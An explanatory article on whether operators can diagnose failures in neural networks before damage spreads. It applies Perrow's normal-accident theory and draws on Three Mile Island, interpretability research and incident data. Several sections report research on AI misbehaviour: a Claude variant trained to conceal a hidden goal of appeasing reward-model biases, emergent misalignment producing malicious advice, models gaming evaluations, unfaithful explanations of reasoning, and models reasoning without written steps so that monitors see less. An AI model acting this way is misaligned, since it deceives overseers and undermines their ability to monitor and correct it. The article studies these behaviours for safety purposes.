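# Diagnosing failures in neural networks: is there time before the damage spreads?

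## What is the argument, and what does it compare?

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training. A computer adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes the rules the program follows. Companies and public bodies now build such programs into larger systems, alongside ordinary software, machinery and people. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can read the code to find the faulty instruction. A learned component has numerical settings instead of written instructions, so finding out why it failed may take a long time.

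An argument about accidents starts from that slowness. The operators of a failing system have limited time before the damage spreads too far to undo. If they need longer than that to find out why a learned component failed, they may lose a system that they would have saved had the fault been in a pump or in ordinary code. Moderate dependence between the system's parts would be enough for this to happen, even if not every fault spreads at once. The argument also doesn't require an AI with aims of its own.

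### Perrow's two properties

The vocabulary comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, then chemical plants, aircraft and ships. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) traces a class of accidents to two properties of the system itself.

One property is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. For example, two units may disturb each other because they sit side by side or share a supply, even though no drawing connects them. The other property is tight coupling, a term Perrow took from mechanics, where it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A change in one part of a tightly coupled system quickly affects the others.

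A system can have either property alone. Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, gives a dam and a university as opposite examples. A dam's failure is easy to understand but can't be isolated once it starts. A university is full of unplanned interactions, but it can find another teacher, or delay or retract a bad decision. When a system has both properties, small failures combine in ways the operators don't understand, and spread before the operators can respond. Perrow called this a "normal" accident because it is built into the system, however rarely it happens. He thought such accidents were inevitable. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reject that conclusion as too pessimistic but accept that both properties raise the risk.

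Perrow's checklist for tight coupling includes processing that cannot wait, steps that must follow a fixed order, and only one method of reaching the goal. It also includes little slack in supplies, equipment and staff, and no buffers or substitutes except those that designers put there in advance. Only the first item mentions time explicitly, but the others also affect how much time people have. During a fault, a spare tank, a second route or a step that someone can postpone holds off the harm while people look for its source.

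Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) reports that in the reactor design used at the plant, the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, could boil dry in two or three minutes. In two designs by other firms, this would take 15 and 30 minutes. Perrow describes the short time as an instance of tight coupling.

But whether two minutes is short depends on how long people take to understand a fault, a comparison that later readers of Perrow have made. The blog post *Sources of technology failure*, from Understanding Society, explains tight coupling as having very little time to diagnose a failure before it affects other subsystems. An Ohio University *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* says that a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly "on the scale of human thinking times". Interactive complexity also affects the comparison, because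 it makes faults take longer to understand. In complex industrial systems, Perrow wrote, the interactions in a normal accident are generally incomprehensible "for some critical period of time".

### Three Mile Island

At 36 seconds past four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor began to stop. Heat built up in the reactor's cooling water, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to reduce it. Eight seconds into the accident, the reactor shut down automatically. At 13 seconds, the pressure was falling again and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

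The control room had a light for this valve. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent, and that the operators took it to mean the valve had shut. They also misinterpreted the rising water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure. They had been trained to take a high level as a sign of plenty of water and never to let the tank fill completely, so within five minutes they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Soon afterwards the water in the reactor began turning to steam, which pushed more water into the tank and raised the reading further.

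There were clues that the valve was open. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in its drain pipe as a sign, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But leaks had kept that pipe close to 200°F during normal operation, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat came from the valve opening briefly at the start. More than a hundred alarms also went off within minutes, which made the problem harder to diagnose.

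At 6:22, after the relief valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, the operators shut a backup valve on the same line, which stopped the leak. Their reason is still unclear. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew shut the valve because they could think of nothing else to do.

By then the top of the core stood above the water and some of the fuel rods had probably ruptured. The core partly melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Perrow thought that without the insight of someone who had just arrived, the whole core might have melted and broken through the containment. The operators therefore faced at least two deadlines. They acted too late to save the reactor but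 in time to prevent a large release.

### The timeline of a failure

Nuclear engineers have turned this kind of race into arithmetic. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (2022), a method for estimating the chance of human error, starts a clock when the event begins. The "system time window" runs from that moment until action no longer does any good, for instance because the core is already damaged. Subtract the delay before the operators receive and acknowledge a cue that something is wrong, and what remains is the time available:

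$$T_{\text{available}} = T_{\text{window}} - T_{\text{delay}}$$

The analyst compares the time available with the time required, which is the time to detect, understand and decide, plus the time to carry out the action. Both are uncertain, so the analyst gives each a probability distribution and works out how likely the time required is to exceed the time available.

Earlier methods had already treated the chance of diagnosis as dependent on time. *Simulation and Non Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (Idaho National Laboratory (INL), 2014) describes one in which the chance that an operator has diagnosed an abnormal event starts at zero and climbs towards certainty as time passes, with ten minutes added for a second event. Its probability curves were based on expert opinion rather than data. A later method took its curves from experiments with operators in the 1980s.

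For systems with learned components, the same timeline needs more stages, because the NRC's single stage of "understanding" covers two quite different steps. The table lists the stages, using Three Mile Island as the example.

| Stage | Meaning | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Something goes wrong in one part | The relief valve sticks open 13 seconds in |
| Detection | People notice that something is wrong | Alarms sound almost at once |
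| Localization | They find which component or which change is at fault | By 6:22 at the earliest, if the crew knew what they were shutting off |
| Diagnosis | They find out why the component fails, well enough to predict when it will fail again | Not needed to stop the leak |
| Containment | They stop the harm, whether or not they know the cause | The backup valve closes at 6:22 |
| Repair | They change the component so that the failure does not come back | After the accident the manufacturer has the reactor shut down whenever the turbine does, and so relies less on the valve |

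Containment can come before diagnosis, or even before localization. Propagation time is how long a fault takes to spread from where it starts to a stated level of damage. The recovery window is the time from the start of the fault until people can no longer undo the harm or keep it within a stated limit. The limit has to be stated because one accident can have a short window for one harm and a long window for another, as the two deadlines of 1979 show.

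Localization and diagnosis are easy to confuse, partly because people use "diagnosis" for both in everyday speech. The crew at Three Mile Island lacked localization for two hours. They needed to know that the relief valve was stuck open, but could find out why later.

Engineers who run large online services separate localization from diagnosis. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such services handle incidents, lists them as successive stages. It gives the example of a payment service whose new release never clears its stored data. Memory fills, payments slow down, customers' requests repeat automatically, and the extra traffic makes the delay worse. Restarting a machine relieves the symptom for a while, but going back to the previous release removes the cause.

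An engineer could choose that second remedy through localization alone, knowing only that the trouble began with the release. Diagnosis would mean knowing about the stored data, which would let the engineer say which other releases will fail in the same way. Engineers in this field use "root cause" for both. Zhao and colleagues define it as the earliest condition in the chain on which an operator could have acted, so a faulty release counts as a root cause before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Identifying a cause is laborious even in ordinary software. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) describes engineers going back and forth repeatedly, each inspecting a different aspect, before they find one.

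Now suppose the payment service also has a fraud filter, which is a neural network, and after an update the filter starts blocking honest customers. By comparing dates, engineers may find within the hour that the update caused the problem. They would still have to work out why the new version mistakes these customers for thieves and which customers it will block next. In ordinary software, the changed lines of code would guide them, but here there are no such lines.

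### The premises

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Correcting a failure requires diagnosing it within the recovery window.
2. Diagnosing a learned component takes much longer than diagnosing ordinary software or machinery.
3. Many systems that contain learned components have recovery windows long enough for ordinary diagnosis but too short for the diagnosis of a learned component.
4. Therefore moderately coupled systems with learned components behave like tightly coupled ones.

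Moderate coupling means coupling loose enough for operators to diagnose and repair an ordinary fault in time, though with little time to spare. Premise 1 concerns what a correction needs, premise 2 compares two kinds of component, and premise 3 is about how many real systems fall into a certain band. If $W$ is the recovery window and $D$ is the time from the start of a fault to a correction based on a diagnosis, the band is

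$$D_{\text{ordinary}} < W < D_{\text{learned}}$$

Suppose a fault in the payment service does lasting harm after three days. Engineers who need six hours to find and fix a bug in ordinary code have plenty of time. If they need two weeks to fix the fraud filter, which is a learned component, they have far too little, even though the filter is linked no more tightly to the rest of the service than before. If lasting harm took a month, they could fix either fault in time. They would be too late for both if it took ten minutes, so the learned component would make no difference to the outcome.

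In this argument, coupling is therefore relative to diagnosis time, not a fixed property of the system. The time available before damage spreads can also vary within one type of plant. Perrow recounts that in September 1977 the same kind of relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency pumps. They soon found the failed valve and bypassed it before the core was damaged. Their reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity, so it had less heat to shed and they had more time to diagnose the fault, though they were also quicker to find it.

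The argument also allows the time needed for diagnosis to vary. If a learned component replaces an ordinary one, the system becomes more tightly coupled, even if its connections and buffers stay the same, because the people running it need longer to understand it. A faster method of diagnosis would make the system less tightly coupled again.

This argument goes further than Perrow's theory, which other writers have since applied to AI. His checklist describes the plant but leaves out the speed of the people in it. The obscurity that concerned him was mostly in how parts interact, whereas a learned component is obscure inside. He came close to this case when he discussed processes that transform materials, such as those in a chemical plant. He observed that people generally know what works in these processes but sometimes not why, and that small failures are then especially likely to spread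 unexpectedly.

The likeness claimed in step 4 is only in time. Perrow thought operators of a tightly coupled plant could improvise very little, because the process allows few substitutes beyond those its designers supplied. A moderately coupled system with a learned component may still have a second supplier, a manual procedure or a clerk who can take over the queue.

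## How is a fault in a neural network diagnosed, and what takes the time?

In ordinary code, an engineer can compare what a line does with what its writer intended. Engineers can't do this with the payment service's fraud filter. A computer makes each of the filter's decisions by multiplying and adding with its settings, which may number in the billions. When the filter blocks an honest customer, a large share of those settings affected the result. Engineers can print out every setting, but none is wrong in the way a line of code can be, because nobody decided what any single one should be. The same settings also produce the filter's correct decisions, so an engineer who adjusts some of them to let one honest customer through may also let a thief through. In a review on the website Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations compare this kind of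 work to biology, where mechanisms also emerge without anyone programming them.

To diagnose a fault, engineers reproduce the failure, check whether the network or the software around it is at fault, find what in the input triggers the failure, look for the mechanism inside the network, and trace that mechanism back to the training, roughly in that order. Most of the tools come from research on language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

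### Making the failure happen again

A fraud filter normally gives the same score for the same input, so an engineer who has kept the blocked transaction and the right version of the filter can repeat the error at will. A language model's errors are harder to reproduce. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random, so a question that produced a bad answer may not produce it again.

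If a failure has probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For this chance to reach 95 per cent, $n$ must be about $3/p$. A failure that turns up once in a thousand runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs to catch. After a repair, the engineer needs about 3,000 clean runs to be equally confident that the rate has dropped below one in a thousand. Computers can do the runs in parallel, so this may not take long, provided the engineer can recreate the conditions of the failure.

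Reproducing the failure is often the hard part. Many language models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. The web pages and files an agent used may have changed since, and if nobody logged them, the engineer has to guess what they contained. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and recommends that developers keep logs good enough to reproduce worrying behaviour. In a post introducing the report, Taylor lists incident response, logging and reproducibility among the field's neglected areas. The report also describes "evaluation gaming", in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Such a failure may not reappear in the laboratory even if the logs are complete.

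### The network or the software around it

A wrong output doesn't prove that the network is at fault. A company's chatbot, for example, consists of a language model plus standing instructions, a search tool that fetches documents, filters, and code that passes text between them. To test the network alone, an engineer can feed it the recorded input directly. If the bad output comes back, the network can produce it without the rest of the software running.

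The engineer can also swap versions. Suppose the payment service updated both its fraud filter and its other software last week. The engineer can run the blocked transactions through all four combinations of old and new. If the failure appears whenever the new filter is present, the filter is the likely cause, and the same test applies to the other software. If it appears only when both are new, the problem is how they interact, which was Perrow's main concern.

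Localization of this kind can be quick, but it can also mislead. For example, the new software might send amounts in pence where the old software sent pounds. The filter would then receive a £40 purchase as 4,000 and block it. Replaying the recorded input would reproduce the error, and an engineer who stopped there would spend days studying a filter that works as it did before. The engineer also has to check whether the input was right.

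### What in the input sets it off

Next the engineer removes parts of the input and tests again. If a transaction has 40 fields, blanking them one at a time takes 40 tests. But two fields may matter only in combination, and testing every pair takes 780 more. Testing every possible subset would take about a trillion. A transaction with no amount or no date is also unlike anything in the filter's training data, so the score may change because a field is blank rather than because its value mattered.

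Calculus offers a cheaper estimate. If some part of the computation has the value $a$, and $y$ is the output in question, its contribution is roughly

$$a \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

The derivative measures how fast the output changes as $a$ changes, and multiplying by $a$ approximates how much the output would fall if $a$ dropped to zero. One backward pass gives this estimate for every part of the network. The estimate is reliable only where the output changes almost linearly, so researchers check it for the parts that matter by removing them.

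The engineer ends up with a list of the words or fields that mattered in this case. That may be enough for a crude rule, such as sending all such transactions to a clerk. But the engineer can't tell from the list why those words or fields had that effect, or which other combinations would have it too.

### Inside the network

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and turns it into another list for the next layer. Researchers can set one of these numbers to zero, run the network again and see whether the bad output goes away. They call this ablation, and it is the same test as blanking a field, but inside the network. Ablation gives direct evidence that a part matters, but each one takes another run, and even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, the individual units whose activations make up the lists. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues,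 2026) therefore uses the derivative estimate to pick out candidates. It adds up the scores of the five most likely next tokens and keeps only the neurons that account for at least half a per cent of that total.

Knowing which neurons matter still leaves the question of what they do. A single neuron is often active in texts that seem to have nothing in common. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the activations of the first. If $x$ is the list of activations at some layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

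$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activations, and $f_i$ is how strongly that pattern is present. The training keeps nearly all the $f_i$ at zero for any given text. Researchers call each pattern a feature and name it by reading texts in which it is strongly present. They can also test it by "steering": they add a multiple of $d_i$ to the activations and see how the output changes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a single layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. That is too many to read through, so a diagnosis needs some way of choosing among them.

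One way to diagnose a fault is to trace a single output back through the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with a replacement model, which swaps parts of the original network for components that imitate them using readable features. This produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features active on one prompt and whose links show how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output.

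A common test prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a language model should continue with "Austin". In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced this prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and discarded the weaker features, leaving 42. The next step is to group such features by meaning, for example into those for Dallas, Texas, capitals, and producing the word "Austin". The links between features then suggest that Dallas leads to Texas, and that Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin.

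The network might instead have memorised the whole sentence from its training text, in which case the Texas features would be a by-product. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a test that distinguishes these possibilities. The researchers found the same route in Claude, the company's own model, and when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on the intermediate step. If Claude had answered wrongly, the researchers could have checked whether it had misidentified the state or failed to recall the right capital.

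In the same study, the researchers came closer to diagnosing a real fault, which is that language models sometimes invent facts about people. They found a mechanism in Claude that is on by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information. Features for well-known names switch it off, which lets Claude answer questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan. But a name can be familiar enough to activate those features even when Claude has no other information about the person, and Claude then makes something up. When the researchers activated the features artificially, Claude replied quite consistently that Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays chess.

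This explanation meets the standard for diagnosis, at least for one kind of error, because an engineer could use it to predict new failures on names that appear in the training text with little said about them. The Dallas graph doesn't meet that standard because it explains only one output on one prompt. A researcher has to trace other prompts to learn whether the model generally uses the same route.

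### Hours per circuit

Anthropic stated in March 2025 that understanding one of these circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. A circuit is the part of the network's computation that mattered for the output. The computer produces the graph, and people then spend those hours sorting and naming the features and checking the explanation. Patel and colleagues put the time to fully annotate a graph at one to two researcher-hours.

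A few hours would fit inside many recovery windows, but that figure is for one prompt, much shorter than a typical customer query with its instructions and attached documents. The researchers also choose prompts where they have some hope of understanding the model's behaviour. If an engineer needed to find what 100 failed outputs have in common, annotating every graph by hand would take 100 to 200 hours, before anyone tested a hypothesis.

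Since then researchers have improved both the graphs and the speed of reading them. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software that lets anyone produce attribution graphs for several open models. The first graphs did not explain an important part of the network's computation, namely how the attention mechanism selects which information to move from one position in the text to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added this explanation.

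The larger change came in 2026, when language models took over the sorting and naming. Arora and colleagues published a fully automated system in April. They grade a description of a group of neurons by having another language model use it to predict where those neurons matter, then measuring how well the predictions correlate with the facts. On the state capitals task, automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for descriptions written by people. Automatic descriptions of a group's effects on the output scored 0.81, against 0.65 for those written by people. The system also found groups of neurons behind a case in which Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful medical advice.

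Patel and colleagues published an even simpler method in August. It has a cheap language model group the features by their descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. In 97 of 100 Dallas-type questions, the method found the intermediate state or country. Suppressing the group it had found made the right answer less likely, which is evidence that the group contributed to the answer and wasn't just well named.

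At these prices, the 100 graphs that would have taken weeks to annotate cost between $5 and $60. So the hours that Anthropic reported in 2025 are no longer a fair estimate of the time needed to annotate a graph, at least for simple behaviour in small models. Gemma-2-2B has about two billion settings and is far simpler than the models that companies now sell. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found their labels too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. They also ran their method on 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most interesting graphs, and found two worth describing. This is a useful way to find hypotheses, but an engineer with a failing service needs to explain a particular failure.

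Two other limits have little to do with the effort of labelling. The first is that the graph is incomplete and may be misleading. Anthropic acknowledged that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what researchers see may come from their tools and not from the network. A fault in the part the method misses won't appear in the graph. The second limit is the difficulty of generalizing from one case. Arora and colleagues observe that even a correct circuit leaves open whether it holds for other outputs, and they list this among the questions researchers had not investigated. This gap matters more than the effort of producing a graph, because diagnosis here means being able to predict the next failure. *Loss of Oversight* similarly reports that although developers have begun to use simple probes of a model's activations in some products,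 more advanced methods are still experimental and not mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

### A fault that researchers planted

Researchers can test whether these tools can uncover an unknown fault by planting one. In an experiment that Anthropic describes briefly, researchers trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of appeasing the biases of reward models, the networks that developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. A biased reward model may favour an answer for something unrelated to its quality. The variant was reluctant to reveal its goal when researchers asked it directly, but they found features for appeasing the biases among its activations.

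The result shows that people can find a cause inside a network when its answers don't reveal it. But the case was favourable, because somebody knew the right answer and could confirm it, and the fault was of an unusual kind. Taylor thinks that auditors can usually find planted goals when the model can report on them, and that faults the model can't report on are usually much harder to catch. Taylor's examples of these include backdoors, in which a particular trigger produces bad behaviour, and misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A fraud filter that mistakes honest customers for thieves has no goal to report, so in this respect it is one of the hard cases.

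### Tracing a fault to its training

An engineer who knows which part of the training produced the mechanism behind a fault can remove the cause and look for other damage from the same source. The cleanest test would be to retrain the network without the suspect examples and see whether the fault remains. But retraining a large language model is very expensive, and nobody could test a million suspect documents one by one this way. Engineers use two cheaper approaches instead.

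Researchers can compare the network before and after a stage of training. If the fault appears only afterward, something in that stage produced it, and comparing activations may show what changed. Researchers can also start from the mechanism behind the fault and search the training data for examples connected with it. These examples are only candidates, and confirming that they caused the fault requires further training with or without them.

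Researchers have applied both approaches to a failure called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in February 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished network further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had security holes. Afterwards the model gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ways to get money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

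In June 2025, about four months after the discovery, Wang and colleagues published one of the first accounts of the mechanism. They proceeded in this way:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much each of the 2.1 million features had increased on average.
2. They kept the 1,000 or so features with the largest increases.
3. They steered the model with each of these, and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers in the original model and suppressed them in the damaged ones.
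4. They read the texts in which these ten were most active.

The strongest feature was most active in toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other features were related to sarcasm. Their explanation is that the network had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. In this account, the fine-tuning strengthened a bad character because that was an easy way to make bad advice more likely, and this also strengthened the character's other habits.

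An engineer who monitors the toxic persona feature could see trouble coming before the test for malicious answers detects it. When only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero on the test. When the examples were health advice, malicious answers appeared once a quarter of them were bad.

The repair did not depend on this diagnosis. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 training steps, which they count as 120 examples, it gave almost no malicious answers. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving half a per cent of answers malicious. Anyone could have tried this on the day the fault was discovered, guessing that good examples might undo bad ones.

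It is less clear how complete the repair was. On a wider set of tests, some of the bad behaviours had declined after 180 steps but had not returned to their original level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. An engineer who doesn't know the mechanism can check a repair only against the failures that somebody has thought to test for. Wang and colleagues say that their result applies to this specific type of misalignment and doesn't show that light retraining will fix others.

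The four months are only a rough guide to how long diagnosis takes, because they include writing up and don't account for how many people worked on it. This was also an easy case, as the authors point out. Betley and colleagues had already identified the behaviour and supplied questions that reliably brought it out. Another language model could recognise the malicious answers. The damage came from a brief, narrow piece of training, and an undamaged copy of the network was available for comparison. The researchers could therefore reproduce the failure and knew which training step had caused it, so they only had to find the mechanism. A company whose model goes wrong after months of mixed training may have none of these advantages.

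The explanation was still changing more than a year later. In May 2026, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) linked the effect to a breakdown in how the network keeps different characters distinct, but left open whether the shift towards harmful characters could happen without that breakdown. In July, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objected that a pattern found in a damaged model might merely describe the damage. It therefore used a pattern extracted before any harmful fine-tuning, which is better evidence that the pattern is a cause. In August, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the features to the original training text. A search of one million sampled web documents returned recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

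These studies mostly refine the 2025 account, which would have been good enough for many purposes. Diagnosis has no natural end point, so the time it takes depends on how much an operator needs to predict.

### Written reasoning

Some networks provide a much faster source of evidence. Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and engineers can read this text in minutes. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model by rewarding insecure code, and its written reasoning afterwards sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". That phrase would have given a reader a strong hint of the mechanism without an autoencoder. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that monitors that check written reasoning catch more misbehaviour than monitors that check only actions, and that longer reasoning is typically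 more informative. Fraud filters and image classifiers normally produce no written reasoning, so engineers can use this shortcut for only some of the learned components in use.

A model's explanation of its reasoning can also be wrong about the computation. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but they found that one path in the network had estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked to compute the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. An engineer who relied on such an explanation to find the cause of an error would look in the wrong place.

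By late 2026 written reasoning was becoming less dependable as evidence. In March OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly poor at controlling what their reasoning text contained, which suggested that they would also be poor at hiding things in it. The company's November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that better initial training and some design changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing anything down. Later stages of training can increase its control over what it does write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how readable a model is, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

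AISI came to a similar view from its own tests of new models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts understanding what happened after an incident as part of oversight, alongside tracking agents while they work. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives one of the measurements. Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. An engineer investigating a failure may therefore have less text showing how the model reached the error.

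Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less readable, each in a different way, and monitoring improved in all three. A developer would have to apply this training before a failure for the text to help diagnose it.

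## How long has diagnosis taken in real failures?

The argument's second premise is that people need much longer to diagnose a learned component than to diagnose ordinary software. Wang and colleagues explained emergent misalignment about four months after its discovery, which fits the premise, but they worked in a laboratory, with no customers waiting for a fix. Companies have to diagnose faults while those faults are doing harm. A few have published what went wrong and when, and Microsoft has let researchers compare its AI services with the rest of its cloud.

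Most published times run until the harm stopped or someone closed a bug report, so they include much more than diagnosis. A failure can last for weeks because people are slow to detect or locate it, which doesn't show that the failing part was hard to understand.

### Incidents at Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with an equal number in its other cloud services. The generative AI services produce text or images and include the GPT models that Microsoft runs for business customers. The incidents date from June 2020 to February 2024. Time to mitigate is the time until the harm from an incident ends, whether or not engineers have found the cause.

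| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors caught | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Incidents that engineers ended with an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

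Company policy kept the real length of a time unit secret, so outsiders can interpret only the ratio of the two averages. Dividing them gives 1.72, meaning that incidents in the AI services lasted 1.72 times as long as the others on average. Chen and colleagues also state the ratio as 1.83 and do not explain the difference.

The argument depends on a bigger gap than this. In the payment service example, engineers needed six hours to fix ordinary code and two weeks, 56 times as long, to fix the fraud filter. At Microsoft's ratio, the filter would take ten or eleven hours. Using a learned filter instead of ordinary code would then change the outcome only if lasting harm began between the sixth hour and the eleventh.

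A few very long cases can raise an average, and this average also depends on how engineers set priorities. In the AI services, low-severity incidents took the longest to end because engineers left them for later. But incidents in the AI services lasted longer than those in other services at every level of severity and with every type of remedy, so something about the AI services does slow engineers down.

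Much of the delay may have come from how new the services were. At the time, 45.9 per cent of them were still in development or on preview release. They had fewer kinds of automatic monitor, and people had to report many incidents that a monitor should have caught. Without a monitor's alert, the later work also takes longer, because the alert usually names the failing service and often links to a troubleshooting guide. Incidents that monitors caught ended sooner, and engineers had to pass 9.3 per cent of them to a different team, against 14.3 per cent of those that people reported.

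Chen and colleagues then used engineers' notes to sort a smaller set of severe incidents by cause. Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out chips and network faults, caused 27.2 per cent of them, wrong settings 24.5 per cent, code bugs 21.5 per cent, misuse by customers 14.1 per cent and operators' mistakes 12.7 per cent. These five categories cover all the incidents, and none is a fault in what a neural network has learned. Yet in 10.7 per cent of the incidents, the main symptom was poor or invalid content from a model.

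The networks themselves may cause serious incidents more often than they appear to in this sample, because Chen and colleagues included only incidents with a detailed analysis of the root cause. That leaves out incidents that engineers ended but never explained, and faults inside a network are likely to be among them. A model that makes the same mistake every day may also never count as an incident.

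The researchers name difficult root-cause analysis as one reason for the delay, though their example is not about opaque settings. When a model gives an unexpected answer, the cause may be faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a defect in the code or misuse. Ordinary software with a broken part often stops with an error message that points to the part. A language model on a faulty chip may keep running and produce gibberish, so the engineer has to check each possible source in turn. A network can therefore delay localization even when the network itself has no fault.

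Engineers frequently stopped the harm without repairing its cause. Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of the severe incidents, but code changes ended only 7.6 per cent, because writing, testing and releasing a change takes longer than on-call engineers can usually wait. In 15.2 per cent of cases they rolled back to an earlier version. In others they improvised, such as by blocking one customer who was getting round a limit. Fully explaining such an incident may have taken much longer than mitigating it, so the ratio of 1.7 or 1.8 could understate the gap in diagnosis time. The ratio could also overstate that gap, given how new the services were.

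### Bug reports in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish the opening and closing dates of their bug reports. Researchers have used these dates to compare how long reports of machine learning bugs and other bugs stay open, and have reached different conclusions.

*Comparative analysis of real issues in open-source machine learning projects* (Lai, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) compared 147 machine learning issues with 147 other issues from the same 27 projects. An issue could be a bug or a requested improvement. The researchers took equal numbers of each kind from each project, so that a slow team would affect both groups alike. The median machine learning issue stayed open for 25 days, compared with 11 for the others. The fixes were of similar size, with medians of 88 and 80 lines of code. Both results matched the predictions the researchers had published before collecting the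 data, in *Comparative analysis of real bugs in open-source Machine Learning projects* (2022).

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but it is smaller than the medians suggest. The researchers' test statistic implies that a randomly chosen machine learning issue will have taken longer than a randomly chosen issue of the other kind about 59% of the time.

*Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) compared 109 machine learning bugs with 119 others from 40 systems and found no significant difference in time to fix (p = 0.423). On the same scale, the machine learning bug took longer about 53 times in 100. With samples of this size, the true figure could easily be 59, so the two studies are compatible.

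Machine learning bugs looked harder to fix in other respects. Developers needed more rounds of changes, and more people worked on each fix. Teams accepted 13.7 per cent of these fixes without a review, compared with 37.8 per cent of fixes for other bugs. Morovati and colleagues also warn that the dates do not show how long anyone worked on a bug. If teams dealt with machine learning bugs first, those bugs could have taken more effort in the same number of days.

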